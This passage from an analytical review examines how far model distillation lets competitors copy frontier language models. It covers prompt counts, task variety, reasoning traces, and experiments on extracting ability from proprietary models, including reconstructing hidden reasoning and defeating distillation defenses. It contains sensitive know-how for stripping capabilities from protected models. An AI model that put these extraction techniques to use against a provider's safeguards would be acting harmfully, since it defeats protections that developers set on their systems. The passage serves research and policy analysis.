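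Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* gives results from a wider range of tests. The student scored 56% on a mock version of AIME, against 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it scored lower than Claude on BALROG, a set of games (20% against 33%), and on LiveBench, a mixed test (46% against 59%). We would expect this pattern if students improve mainly on what their prompts cover, but it isn't proof. Epoch AI gives no scores for the Qwen model before distillation, so the student may have improved at games and still trailed Claude. The best models now score 100% on the same mock AIME, 96% on GPQA Diamond and 68% on BALROG.

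Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models, makes the broader claim that competitors can acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. Anthropic doesn't estimate either fraction. It also describes copiers who had Claude grade answers or write tens of thousands of tasks for RL, so they saved more than the cost of writing good answers. If a teacher can also supply useful tasks, prompts become less scarce, although tasks written by a model tend to be tidy and repetitive.

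### The case that copying is only a first step

Lambert agrees that a teacher's outputs are useful but disputes how much they contribute to a finished model. In August 2026, a commentator said that distillation was happening during RL and becoming more important. Lambert replied that Chinese developers can't afford to use the strongest American models that way, and that it wouldn't improve their models much if they could. They use a teacher's outputs earlier in training, to give the model its initial reasoning patterns.

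The arithmetic of RL shows why a first step can matter without doing most of the work. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at a question, and attempt $i$ receives reward $r_i$. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and the one correct attempt gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the advantage is 3.87 for the correct attempt and −0.26 for each failure. Training makes the correct attempt more likely. But if all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

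If the model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%, and 56% when $p$ is 5%. Some training on a teacher's outputs might raise $p$ from 0.1% to 5%. The student would still fail 95% of its attempts, so it would look like a poor copy of the teacher, but the question would be useful for RL about 35 times as often. The developer can then raise the success rate without the teacher.

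The teacher can't easily do the later work for the student. The formula compares the student's own attempts to identify which of its habits succeed. Lambert points out in a February post on Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the computation in RL, and that another model's outputs can't replace them. Someone copying a model therefore still needs chips and a working RL system, however good the teacher's answers are.

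By this reasoning, distillation should help most where the student has almost no ability to begin with. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A developer entering that field would collect some prompts, get answers from a leading model, and use them for an initial round of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important overall because developers now do much more RL, so fine-tuning accounts for a smaller share of the final performance. He expects this trend to continue, but he doesn't measure the share.

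His remark that the best teacher is often an unexpected smaller model supports the same conclusion, because it means a copier gains less from access to the strongest model than its test scores suggest. Two fully open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had great difficulty updating their training recipes to use the strongest models as teachers.

Some people who train models argue that a developer doesn't need a teacher even at the start. The developer can sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on them and repeat until the model is right often enough for RL to improve it. This takes more computation than distillation but needs no access to anyone else's model.

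R1-Zero is the main evidence for this stronger claim. It began RL with no example solutions, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek gave R1 some examples before RL. R1-Zero may still have benefited from other models indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't include them deliberately.

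To address that objection, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. RL brought it to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. So a model can develop better reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, but it needs some ability to begin with. In DeepSeek's early trials with other small models, which had 7 and 16 billion parameters, RL produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the team succeeded only after moving to larger ones.

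People who make this stronger argument say that getting RL started is seldom the hard part. It is harder to build environments that are varied enough and that the model can't cheat, to make the graders reliable, and to keep training stable when some of the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. A developer has to do all of this itself. Like those who think prompts are scarce, they expect a shortage of varied, realistic tasks, but the two sides disagree about whether the developer needs a stronger model to answer them.

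### Distilling from people

The same people also deny that Chinese developers are doing anything unusual. Western AI companies in effect distil from people, because they pay experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and then train models on the results. A developer that trains on Claude's answers is buying a cheaper version of the same kind of data, and if it lost access to Claude it could hire experts instead.

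Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* complicates that last step. Its author, Kevin Xu, visited most of China's leading developers in 2026 and found no full equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, the firms that supply American companies with expert work. One Chinese team had tried local suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. Xu thinks this would change if developers were willing to pay, because the business is easy to enter and has low margins. He expects the loss of American teacher models to be a temporary setback for the developers that depend on them.

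The comparison with human experts also leaves out who writes the prompts. An accountant hired to write training problems can supply the problem as well as the solution, and knows from experience which problems come up at work and which documents are usually missing. Claude can solve an accounting problem, but the copier usually has to supply it. A developer that replaced Claude with human experts would pay more for each answer but might get better prompts.

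### How developers order the stages

Recent technical reports support part of the first-step view. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an Nvidia model whose training after pretraining starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL and on-policy distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an agent small enough to run on a user's device, trained with fine-tuning first, then on-policy distillation, then RL. Both models therefore get a good deal of training after they finish imitating fixed examples.

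The order of the training stages doesn't show how much each one contributes. An early stage can contribute a lot: *Nemotron-Cascade 2* credits fine-tuning, its first step, with giving the model its basic abilities in reasoning, conversation, software engineering and work as an agent. Muse Glimmer's developers had already used distillation to make the base model before the three later stages. In a case like this, there may be no clear answer to whether distillation or RL produced the final model's ability.

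The word "distillation" adds to the difficulty because it covers two common uses of a stronger model. *The distillation panic*, a May 2026 Interconnects post by Lambert, separates them. A developer may use the stronger model to transfer a particular skill, such as mathematical reasoning, or as a general source of data throughout training, including answers, quality judgments and checks for RL. Someone could reasonably say that skill transfer is becoming less important while the general use keeps growing.

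### Where the three views part

Greenblatt and Lambert disagree partly because they are making different comparisons. Greenblatt compares the cost of copying an ability with the cost of creating it by RL. Lambert compares one round of imitation with all the work that goes into a competitive model. Imitation could cost a thirtieth as much as the RL used to train the teacher and still leave most of the work on a competitive model undone.

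The two cases also involve different students. Greenblatt is most confident when teacher and student share a base model, because the student then starts with the same knowledge and mainly has to learn how to use it. A competitor has to start from a different base model. DeepSeek's small students show that copying between different base models can work well in mathematics, where elicitation may have been enough. Abilities that require extraction should be harder to copy.

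A third difference is whether the copy is meant to have a narrow skill or to be generally useful. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student was a cheap and successful copy for someone who wanted a model good at competition mathematics, but an incomplete one for someone who wanted a general assistant. Those who say copying is cheap usually cite the mathematics scores, while those who stress prompts or RL are usually thinking of the general assistant.

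Even when everyone means the same kind of copy, four disagreements remain.

How cheaply a model can be copied depends on how far a student model generalises from few prompts. If training on some kinds of task teaches the student to do many others, nearly anyone can copy the model cheaply. Otherwise, only someone who already has wide and realistic prompts can. The claim that a competitor can cheaply copy a general-purpose model therefore depends on strong generalisation. Greenblatt's argument doesn't, because he allows that a full copy may need a huge number of examples.

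DeepSeek's student models had full reasoning traces, so their success doesn't show that a copier could do as well when a provider hides the traces. Lambert doubts that it could. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small student model scored 3% on school mathematics with answers alone and more than 50% with reasoning traces from three commercial models. On harder problems, the traces added at most about five points.

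People who see copying as a first step think RL can replace missing data if the developer has good environments. DeepSeek found that distillation worked much better than RL for a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same base model with a newer RL method. Neither comparison shows whether RL on one kind of task improves a model at other kinds.

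Anthropic says that the apparently rapid progress of the developers it accuses of distillation depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Interconnects accepts that the largest of the alleged campaigns could have improved a model meaningfully but doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor. These views imply different outcomes for a developer that loses access to the model it copies. Its progress should slow sharply if copying supplies most of its model's ability, but should recover with more spending on computation or human experts if copying is only a first step. If good prompts are the scarce resource, a developer that has collected them could send them to another strong model and lose relatively little.

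## How many prompts a student needs and how realistic they must be

Since 2023, researchers have tested how far a student generalises from its training prompts by changing the prompts and checking what the student could then do. Most tested the student on mathematics, programming or exam questions, and a few tested it on agentic tasks.

### Imitating ChatGPT broadly or on one task

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) compared two ways of copying ChatGPT, using GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models as students.

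For broad imitation, the researchers collected nearly 90,000 examples, mostly conversations that users had shared online. The prompts were real and varied. On average, a prompt's wording overlapped only 8% with that of the most similar prompt, compared with 61% in an established collection of instructions. For targeted imitation, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. They also had it summarise 200,000 passages.

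| Student | Training | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (overlap with reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT (teacher) | | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad training made both students worse at factual questions, while targeted training closed 36% of the smaller student's gap to ChatGPT and 64% of the larger one's. Broad prompts did help with summaries, and the smaller student learned almost as much from them as from the targeted ones. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the larger student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But its scores on general knowledge, programming and school mathematics didn't improve as the researchers added more broad data.

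Training on 6,000 questions written by a model improved factual accuracy more than training on tens of thousands of prompts from real users. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the factual test requires an exact match with a short answer and a student trained on chat may learn to reply in paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the tests.

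Targeted training probably raised the student's scores by eliciting knowledge it already had. Six thousand questions can cover only a small part of the facts in the test, so the student must have known many of the answers already. The researchers think fine-tuning in general mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. They concluded that a broad copy of ChatGPT would need an extremely large and diverse collection of examples, much closer in size to pretraining data, and that building a better base model was more promising. Students have improved greatly since then, and copiers now often have reasoning traces to train on, so the scores themselves are out of date.

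### A thousand examples or fewer

Results from two small, hand-selected collections in 2025 suggested that a student needs very few prompts. s1 has 1,000 problems and LIMO has 817, mainly from mathematics and programming. According to *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025), both projects reported that about 1,000 good reasoning traces greatly improved a student's mathematics.

Li and colleagues then trained the same student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each collection. For comparison, they also trained it on random samples from a pool of 2.8 million questions in many fields, including engineering, medicine and law. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers to all of these questions. The table also includes two larger collections, OpenThoughts 3 and the one DeepSeek used for its own distilled models. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam, and SuperGPQA has questions from 285 graduate disciplines.

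| Training examples | Number | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.1 | 29.0 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.5 | 34.0 | 55.1 | 23.9 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 56.2 | 27.2 |
| Random, many fields | 1,000 | 57.8 | 37.1 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| Random, many fields | 500,000 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 100,000 | 82.2 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 30.0 |
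| DeepSeek's collection | 800,000 | 89.1 | 46.3 | 56.2 | 29.3 |

A thousand random questions did about as well as the hand-picked ones, so careful selection added little. Small collections work because the first examples help the most. On MMLU-Pro, the first 1,000 random examples produced 63% of the improvement that 500,000 produced, and on MATH-500 they produced 38%. Further improvement came more slowly, and Li and colleagues saw no sign that it had stopped at 500,000.

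The last row is better evidence about the kinds of prompt than about their number. The student trained on DeepSeek's collection, which is mostly mathematics and code, scored 31 points higher in competition mathematics than the one trained on 1,000 questions from many fields, but the two were level on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek trained its student separately, so other differences in training may have contributed. But training on Li and colleagues' own collection gave relatively poor results in mathematics, which they attribute to its questions looking unlike those in the mathematics tests.

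A larger student needed fewer examples in mathematics. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gained 2.2 points on MATH-500, while the smaller student gained 9.7. On SuperGPQA, the broadest exam, the larger student gained 4.6 points and the smaller one 3.9, so the larger student still needed more examples there.

An even more extreme result comes from Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*. They copied GPT-3.5-turbo, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters, into Llama 3 8B, one task at a time and with fewer than 100 prompts per task. They tried supervised fine-tuning and their own method, in which the student learns from its own attempts, guided by the teacher's answers.

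| Task | Prompts | Student before | After SFT | After their method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| German to English | 16 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 37.7 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 64 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.8 |

The translation scores are BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a human translation in runs of up to four words, and the PIQA scores are percentages correct. Liang and colleagues summarise their results as a gap of 0 to 3 points on tasks that need extra knowledge, such as translation and question answering. But even with their own method, the gaps in this table are 4.3 points for PIQA and 5.6 to 6.9 for translation.

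Llama 3 could already translate Czech. Sixteen examples are too few to teach a language, and they presumably showed the model what sort of answer to give. The study is good evidence that a copier needs almost no prompts to bring out an ability the student already has, as long as the copier knows which task it wants, but it provides very little evidence about abilities the student lacks.

### A student with the skill and a student without it

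In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) compared these two situations directly, using very small students and GSM8K, a test of school math word problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 points from 100 math prompts and no more from 900. Khilar concludes that the model already had the skill and learned only the format of the answers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters likewise scored the same on MATH-500 after 4,000 prompts as after 1,000.

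SmolLM2-360M began with 3.5% of the problems right, and it kept improving as the number of prompts grew. Khilar trained it on generated mathematics problems, then repeated the training with half of them replaced by ordinary chatbot messages from WildChat. Sorting the runs by the number of mathematics prompts shows what the chat messages contributed:

| Mathematics prompts | Chat prompts | Gain on GSM8K (points) |
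|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.6 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 12.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 15.9 |

The student's mathematics score rose with the number of mathematics prompts, whether or not the student also trained on everyday chat messages, which added nothing to the score. Ten times as many mathematics prompts added only 8.4 points, and after 10,000 of them the student still failed four problems in five.

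The experiment shows that real prompts of other kinds don't make up for a lack of prompts like those the student is tested on. It doesn't show that realistic prompts are useless, because GSM8K tests only school word problems. The student may have become better at other tasks, such as rewriting a cover letter, without any effect on its score.

Khilar also trained the student on 3,000 prompts of which half were real messages about mathematics from WildChat and half were other WildChat messages. The student gained only 2.2 points, compared with 7.6 from 1,500 generated problems and 1,500 chat messages. But the smaller gain could be due to the answers, because the generated problems came with answers from their own data set, while the chat messages came with ChatGPT's original replies. A gain of 2.2 points is also only about nine problems out of 400. All the results for SmolLM2 come from one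 tiny student and two training runs per condition.

### Mixing sources of questions

The most systematic experiments on question choice are in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), and some of the results are evidence against using a wide range of questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than a thousand times, usually on 31,600 examples, and scored it on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They first trained on each source of questions separately and ranked the sources, then mixed the best ones while keeping the number of examples fixed.

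For programming questions, the average score was 39.9 with one source and 41.3 with two. It then fell to 38.6 with four sources, 37.0 with eight and 36.4 with sixteen. Results were similar for mathematics and science, and the researchers concluded that the quality of the questions matters more than their diversity.

The experiment's design favours that conclusion, because each added source had ranked lower than the ones before it. The best programming source beat the worst by 17.2 points, so a mixture of sixteen sources is more varied than a mixture of two but also contains weaker questions. To isolate the effect of variety, the experiment would have to mix sources of equal quality. The tests were also narrow, since a student trained on two kinds of programming puzzle may do very well on programming contests without having learned much about maintaining software.

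Other experiments in the project also showed little need for variety within a subject. Guha and colleagues got slightly better results from asking the teacher 16 times about each of some 2,000 science questions than from asking once about each of 31,600 (an average of 36.2 against 35.0). Whether people or models had written the questions didn't matter either. The best model-written source of mathematics questions led to a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests and the best human-written source to 58.5, and the researchers found no clear pattern across the other sources. So tidy, repetitive prompts don't seem to be much of a handicap for someone who wants to copy a model's ability in competition mathematics.

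Difficulty did matter in mathematics and programming, where keeping the questions that a model judged hardest, or that drew the longest answers from it, improved scores by about 4% to 6% over random selection. Li and colleagues found a smaller benefit from selecting questions on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with a model that doesn't use long reasoning. With 10,000 examples, this beat random selection on all four of their tests by 0.6 to 2.1 points, but with 500,000 it did worse on all four.

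Li and colleagues also tested breadth across subjects by drawing about 850 questions from each of 12 fields. The student trained on these questions scored lower on every benchmark than one trained on a random sample of the same size. Even on SuperGPQA, where a balanced collection should help most, it scored 25.4% rather than 28.8%. They suggest that the pool's questions were too concentrated in a few topics for this to work well. Sampling fields equally may also have replaced demanding science questions with easier ones from fields where hard questions were rare, but the researchers didn't test that.

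Li and colleagues selected examples by the reasoning they contained. They had a model label the strategies in each trace, such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end, and favoured traces that combined several. This beat selection by topic on every test and random selection in most cases. They conclude that variety in ways of reasoning matters more than variety in subjects.

If they are right, a list of subjects would be a poor guide to how much a copier's prompts cover. Two problems from law and chemistry may belong to the same family if the student solves both by eliminating possibilities. Two programming tasks may belong to different families because one takes a single answer and the other takes fifty commands. The finding applies to exam questions, though, where the prompt already contains nearly everything the student needs except background knowledge.

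### Removing examples of an ability

Another way to test transfer is to remove every example of an ability from the prompts and see whether the student acquires it anyway. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tried this in a preliminary experiment, as part of a study of how to make a model permanently lose an unwanted ability. It filtered out all examples of the unwanted material before distillation, but the student still performed well on that material.

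Their explanation is that the removed examples closely resembled the remaining ones, so the teacher's predictions on the remaining examples contained enough information to recover the removed ones. When they repeated the experiment with Korean and English text, which look entirely different, the filtering worked.

The first result resembles the missing 3s in Hinton and colleagues' experiment and is the clearest case here of a student learning something its prompts left out. If the student started from random weights, as in the paper's main experiments, it had no earlier abilities to bring out, so elicitation is an unlikely explanation. The result also depended on the student learning from the teacher's predictions, which someone copying a commercial model often can't see.

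The two results give a rough idea of how far transfer reaches. It filled a gap close to the student's training data but didn't teach it a separate language. Most of the prompts a copier is missing probably fall between those extremes.

### Experiments with agents

Fewer experiments have varied the prompts and then measured performance on agent tasks, and these are more recent. They support using a wide range of prompts more strongly than the mathematics experiments do.

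In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 sources of tasks. For each source, they collected 10,000 recorded runs by a teacher, usually GLM-4.7, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. They tested the trained models on benchmarks that included a sample of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which it works at the command line.

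| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified sample (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (synthetic software faults) | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Users' questions from the SuperUser forum | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| Lowest-ranked source | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Best source alone, in the mixing experiment | 30.7 | 4.5 |
| Best four sources mixed | 29.3 | 8.2 |

Training on synthetic faults produced the student that was best at repairing software, while training on real people's questions about their computers produced the one that was best at command-line work. Mixing four sources barely lowered the score on the software test and nearly doubled it on the command-line test. Adding more sources didn't reliably help. When Raoof and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 100,000 runs, eight sources did slightly better than four, mostly within the margin of error, and sixteen did worse than four on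 every test. The additional sources were also the lower-ranked ones, as in the earlier OpenThoughts experiments.

The larger student stopped improving when the researchers increased its training set from 31,600 runs to 100,000 by having the teacher repeat the same tasks. They took this as a sign that it needed more varied task descriptions. One of the four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 distinct questions, so they had a model rewrite those into more than 21,000 versions. With these included, the same increase in runs improved the student by 7.7 points on the software test and 5.0 on the command-line test. The rewriting added no new underlying problems, so someone short of prompts can apparently get much more from the ones they have by rewording them.

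The same student also improved in areas that its training tasks hardly touched. Its four sources covered software faults, general computer questions and Tezos, but its score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a healthcare test and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a finance test. This is strong evidence of transfer, though the very low initial scores may mean that the untrained model couldn't operate the tools properly. If so, a good part of the gain came from learning to work as an agent at all. Another student, trained on a different and larger collection, reached 62.6% on the healthcare test, so there was more to learn than the four sources covered.

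In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested realism more directly by training coding agents on tasks that hardly any user would request. In one, the agent reads a short description, finds the matching function among thousands and writes a comment there. The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on 4,470 runs of these tasks and improved at three kinds of real work. Its score rose from 7.0% to 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified, from 9.0% to 16.9% on writing software tests, and from 8.3% to 13.5% on building a library.

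Three existing collections consisted entirely of one kind of real work, fixing reported problems. All three made the student much better at that work, but two made it worse at writing tests, lowering its score from 9.0% to 2.8% and 4.4%. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) describes the same weakness in agents trained on existing collections. A copier who collected only problem-fixing tasks would miss most of what users want, because more than 70% of real requests to coding agents were for something else, according to a study cited by Xie and colleagues. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because one of the two collections that lowered the test-writing score dates from 2024 and so can't contain runs by the newer Claude model that wrote part of Hybrid-Gym.

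The artificial tasks worked only when the agent had to search a whole repository and edit its files, as it would in a real task. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers let the agent write its plan in a message instead of in the code. Self-contained programming puzzles transferred poorly, even inside a dummy repository. Variety among repositories also helped, and a student trained on 500 runs from 500 repositories did better than one trained on 500 runs from seven. Using the same repositories as the test brought no advantage. For these agents, the tasks didn't need to be ones a user would want done, but the agent had to work in a realistic setting.

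*CLI-Gym* (2026) likewise found that tasks about software and tasks about repairing a computer's configuration worked best together. *LIMI* (2025) makes the strongest claim in the other direction. Its model scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench test after training on only 78 carefully designed examples, while GLM-4.5, a strong general model, scored 45.1%. Seventy-eight examples can't contain much knowledge of the work, so the student must already have had most of the necessary skills and needed to learn how to combine them.

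Developers still build collections of thousands of environments. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes 10,159 environments, in each of which the agent must reconstruct a whole repository. Its team ran a teacher five times in each environment and discarded the runs with low rewards, which left 10,947 training examples from 5,577 environments. The other environments, about 45% of the total, produced no examples for supervised fine-tuning.

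### Which results bear on copying a leading model

The results with the fewest prompts all look like elicitation. The 16 translated sentences, the 100 mathematics prompts for Qwen and the 1,000 traces of s1 each produced a quick gain in a student that already had relevant training. These results support the view that copying one known skill takes few prompts when the copier has a good base model. Such a copier can use prompts written by a model.

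Only two of the experiments clearly test extraction, and both used small models on simple material. SmolLM2 needed thousands of prompts of the right kind and was still poor at school mathematics. The student in the filtering experiment learned a related ability without any prompts for it, but with the help of the teacher's predictions. We can't reliably estimate from these two experiments how many prompts someone would need to extract, say, the ability to find faults in chip designs. The slow improvement up to 500,000 examples in Li and colleagues' work could be extraction, or it could be elicitation of less accessible knowledge.

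The agent experiments and the broad exams matter most for a generally useful copy, and they support a moderate version of the argument about prompts. A student trained on one kind of task can become worse at others, and a collection dominated by mathematics does little to improve results on a broad exam. But four sources of agent tasks helped the student considerably, artificial tasks transferred to real ones, and neither using sixteen sources nor giving every subject an equal share improved the student. The copier seems to need several well-chosen kinds of task and many different working environments, rather than a faithful sample of everything users send.

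That conclusion is safest for work that resembles the benchmarks, where the agent gets a complete description of the task and a program checks the result. None of these agent experiments measured how a student handles a user who changes the request halfway through, or a job whose success takes a week to judge. Raoof and colleagues came closest when they tested their student on healthcare and finance, but they didn't compare it with a second student whose training added those fields.

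## What access to the reasoning, the token probabilities and the weights adds

Many student models in these experiments trained on full reasoning traces, because their teachers were open models such as DeepSeek-R1. Someone copying a leading American model gets the answers and, at best, a summary of the reasoning. Better access lets a copier learn more from each prompt, although some student models get worse when they imitate another model's reasoning.

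### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. A student trained to reply "408" to 17 × 24 has to do the whole multiplication before it writes its first token. If the teacher's reasoning reads 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408, each step is easy given the text before it, and the student can use the same steps on 23 × 36.

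In symbols, let $z$ be the reasoning and $a$ the final answer. The teacher's probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

A copier who sees only answers can train the student model to match the probability of each answer given the prompt, but the loss doesn't indicate which reasoning to use. A copier who also sees the reasoning traces can train the student separately on the probability of the reasoning given the prompt and the probability of the answer given both the prompt and the reasoning.

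Traces also contain much more information than final answers. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it conveys at most ten bits. A trace of several thousand tokens shows which method the teacher chose and how it checked the result. It also shows how the teacher recovered from a dead end, which a polished answer almost never shows.

Experiments with two teachers and four students compared training on full reasoning traces, compressed traces and answers alone. Compression cut the training text to between 12% and 30% of its original length, but the full traces produced better students at every size. Training on answers alone produced the worst students.

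A reasoning trace still describes the teacher's work on only one prompt. It helps with other prompts to the extent that they need the same methods. A thousand algebra traces may teach a student model to check its work and backtrack on other kinds of problems without teaching it anything about how a tax return is laid out.

### Exact traces against summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, explains why the company protects its models' exact traces. OpenAI had a model of the GPT-6 Astra class work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two copies of the same student on the results, one with the summaries that customers see and one with the exact traces, and gave both a light round of RL. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores with the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000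 tokens by a weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on exact traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on exact traces outscored the student trained on summaries on both tests, before and after RL. But after RL, the student trained on summaries scored higher than the other student had before RL. With a small limit of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and after RL the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% while the other scored 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on exact traces had learned to reason at greater length than the limit allowed.

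OpenAI concluded that a large supply of exact traces, even from permitted work, would give a student skills beyond the original tasks. The experiment partly supports this, because the training tasks were defensive and ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits known software flaws. However, defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, so the student didn't have to generalise far. OpenAI also had suitable tasks to give the teacher, which an outside copier might lack.

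*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports, by contrast, that after students had gone through RL, data easily available from current interfaces improved their reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. The value of full traces may therefore depend on how much training follows.

### Reconstructed reasoning

A copier who can't see the teacher's reasoning may be able to train on a reconstruction of it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a helper model to write plausible reasoning for a teacher's answers. The reconstructed reasoning can differ from the teacher's, as long as it leads to the answer by steps a student can learn.

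They tested the idea on two teachers: R1, whose real traces are available for comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training prompts were 10,000 questions from a public collection. JEEBench consists of exam problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. These are the student's scores when the helper had learned from the traces of a weak open model with 1.5 billion parameters:

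| Student's training | R1 as teacher: MATH-500 | R1 as teacher: JEEBench | GPT-5.4 mini as teacher: MATH-500 | GPT-5.4 mini as teacher: JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Answers and reconstructed reasoning | 71.8 | 36.3 | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| Answers and real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | hidden | hidden |

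With R1 as the teacher, training on real traces raised the JEEBench score by 15.4 points, and training on reconstructed traces raised it by 8.0, about half as much. Training on answers alone lowered the score. On MATH-500, even the real traces added only one point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for that test.

Training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries nearly eliminated the student's ability to solve JEEBench problems. The summaries tend to contain a plan ("first, I'll compute...") without the steps that carry it out, and the student may have learned to write the same way.

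With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and a helper trained on R1's traces instead, the student reached 76.0% on MATH-500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, which is 4.8 and 15.4 points higher than the untrained student. An earlier version of the paper reported larger improvements, from 56.8% to 77.6% on MATH-500 and from 11.7% to 42.3% on JEEBench. Those starting scores are well below the untrained student's scores in the table, so they probably describe a student that training on answers or summaries had already made worse.

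Even that improvement may have little to do with GPT-5.4 mini, because Qwen also reached 43.7% on JEEBench when it trained on R1's own traces, which are openly available. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these tests, and Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be more useful when the teacher is much stronger than the best open model. The results with the weak open model roughly illustrate that case. Training directly on its traces reduced the student's JEEBench score to 19.7%. When the researchers instead used those traces only to train the helper, and trained the student on the helper's reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, the student reached 31.6%, 3.3 points more than without any training.

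Programming scores didn't improve. Qwen scored 28.9% on LiveCodeBench before training. Afterwards it scored 28.9% when the helper had learned from R1 and 25.6% when the helper had learned from the weak model. Zhang and colleagues think the reconstructed reasoning was too much like mathematics to suit code.

The copier in the experiment also had suitable prompts, because the public collection of questions covers mathematics, science, programming and logic, and the tests cover the first three. The answers to 10,000 such questions cost only $173, but that price doesn't include finding questions for a field with no public collection.

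### When another model's text makes a student worse

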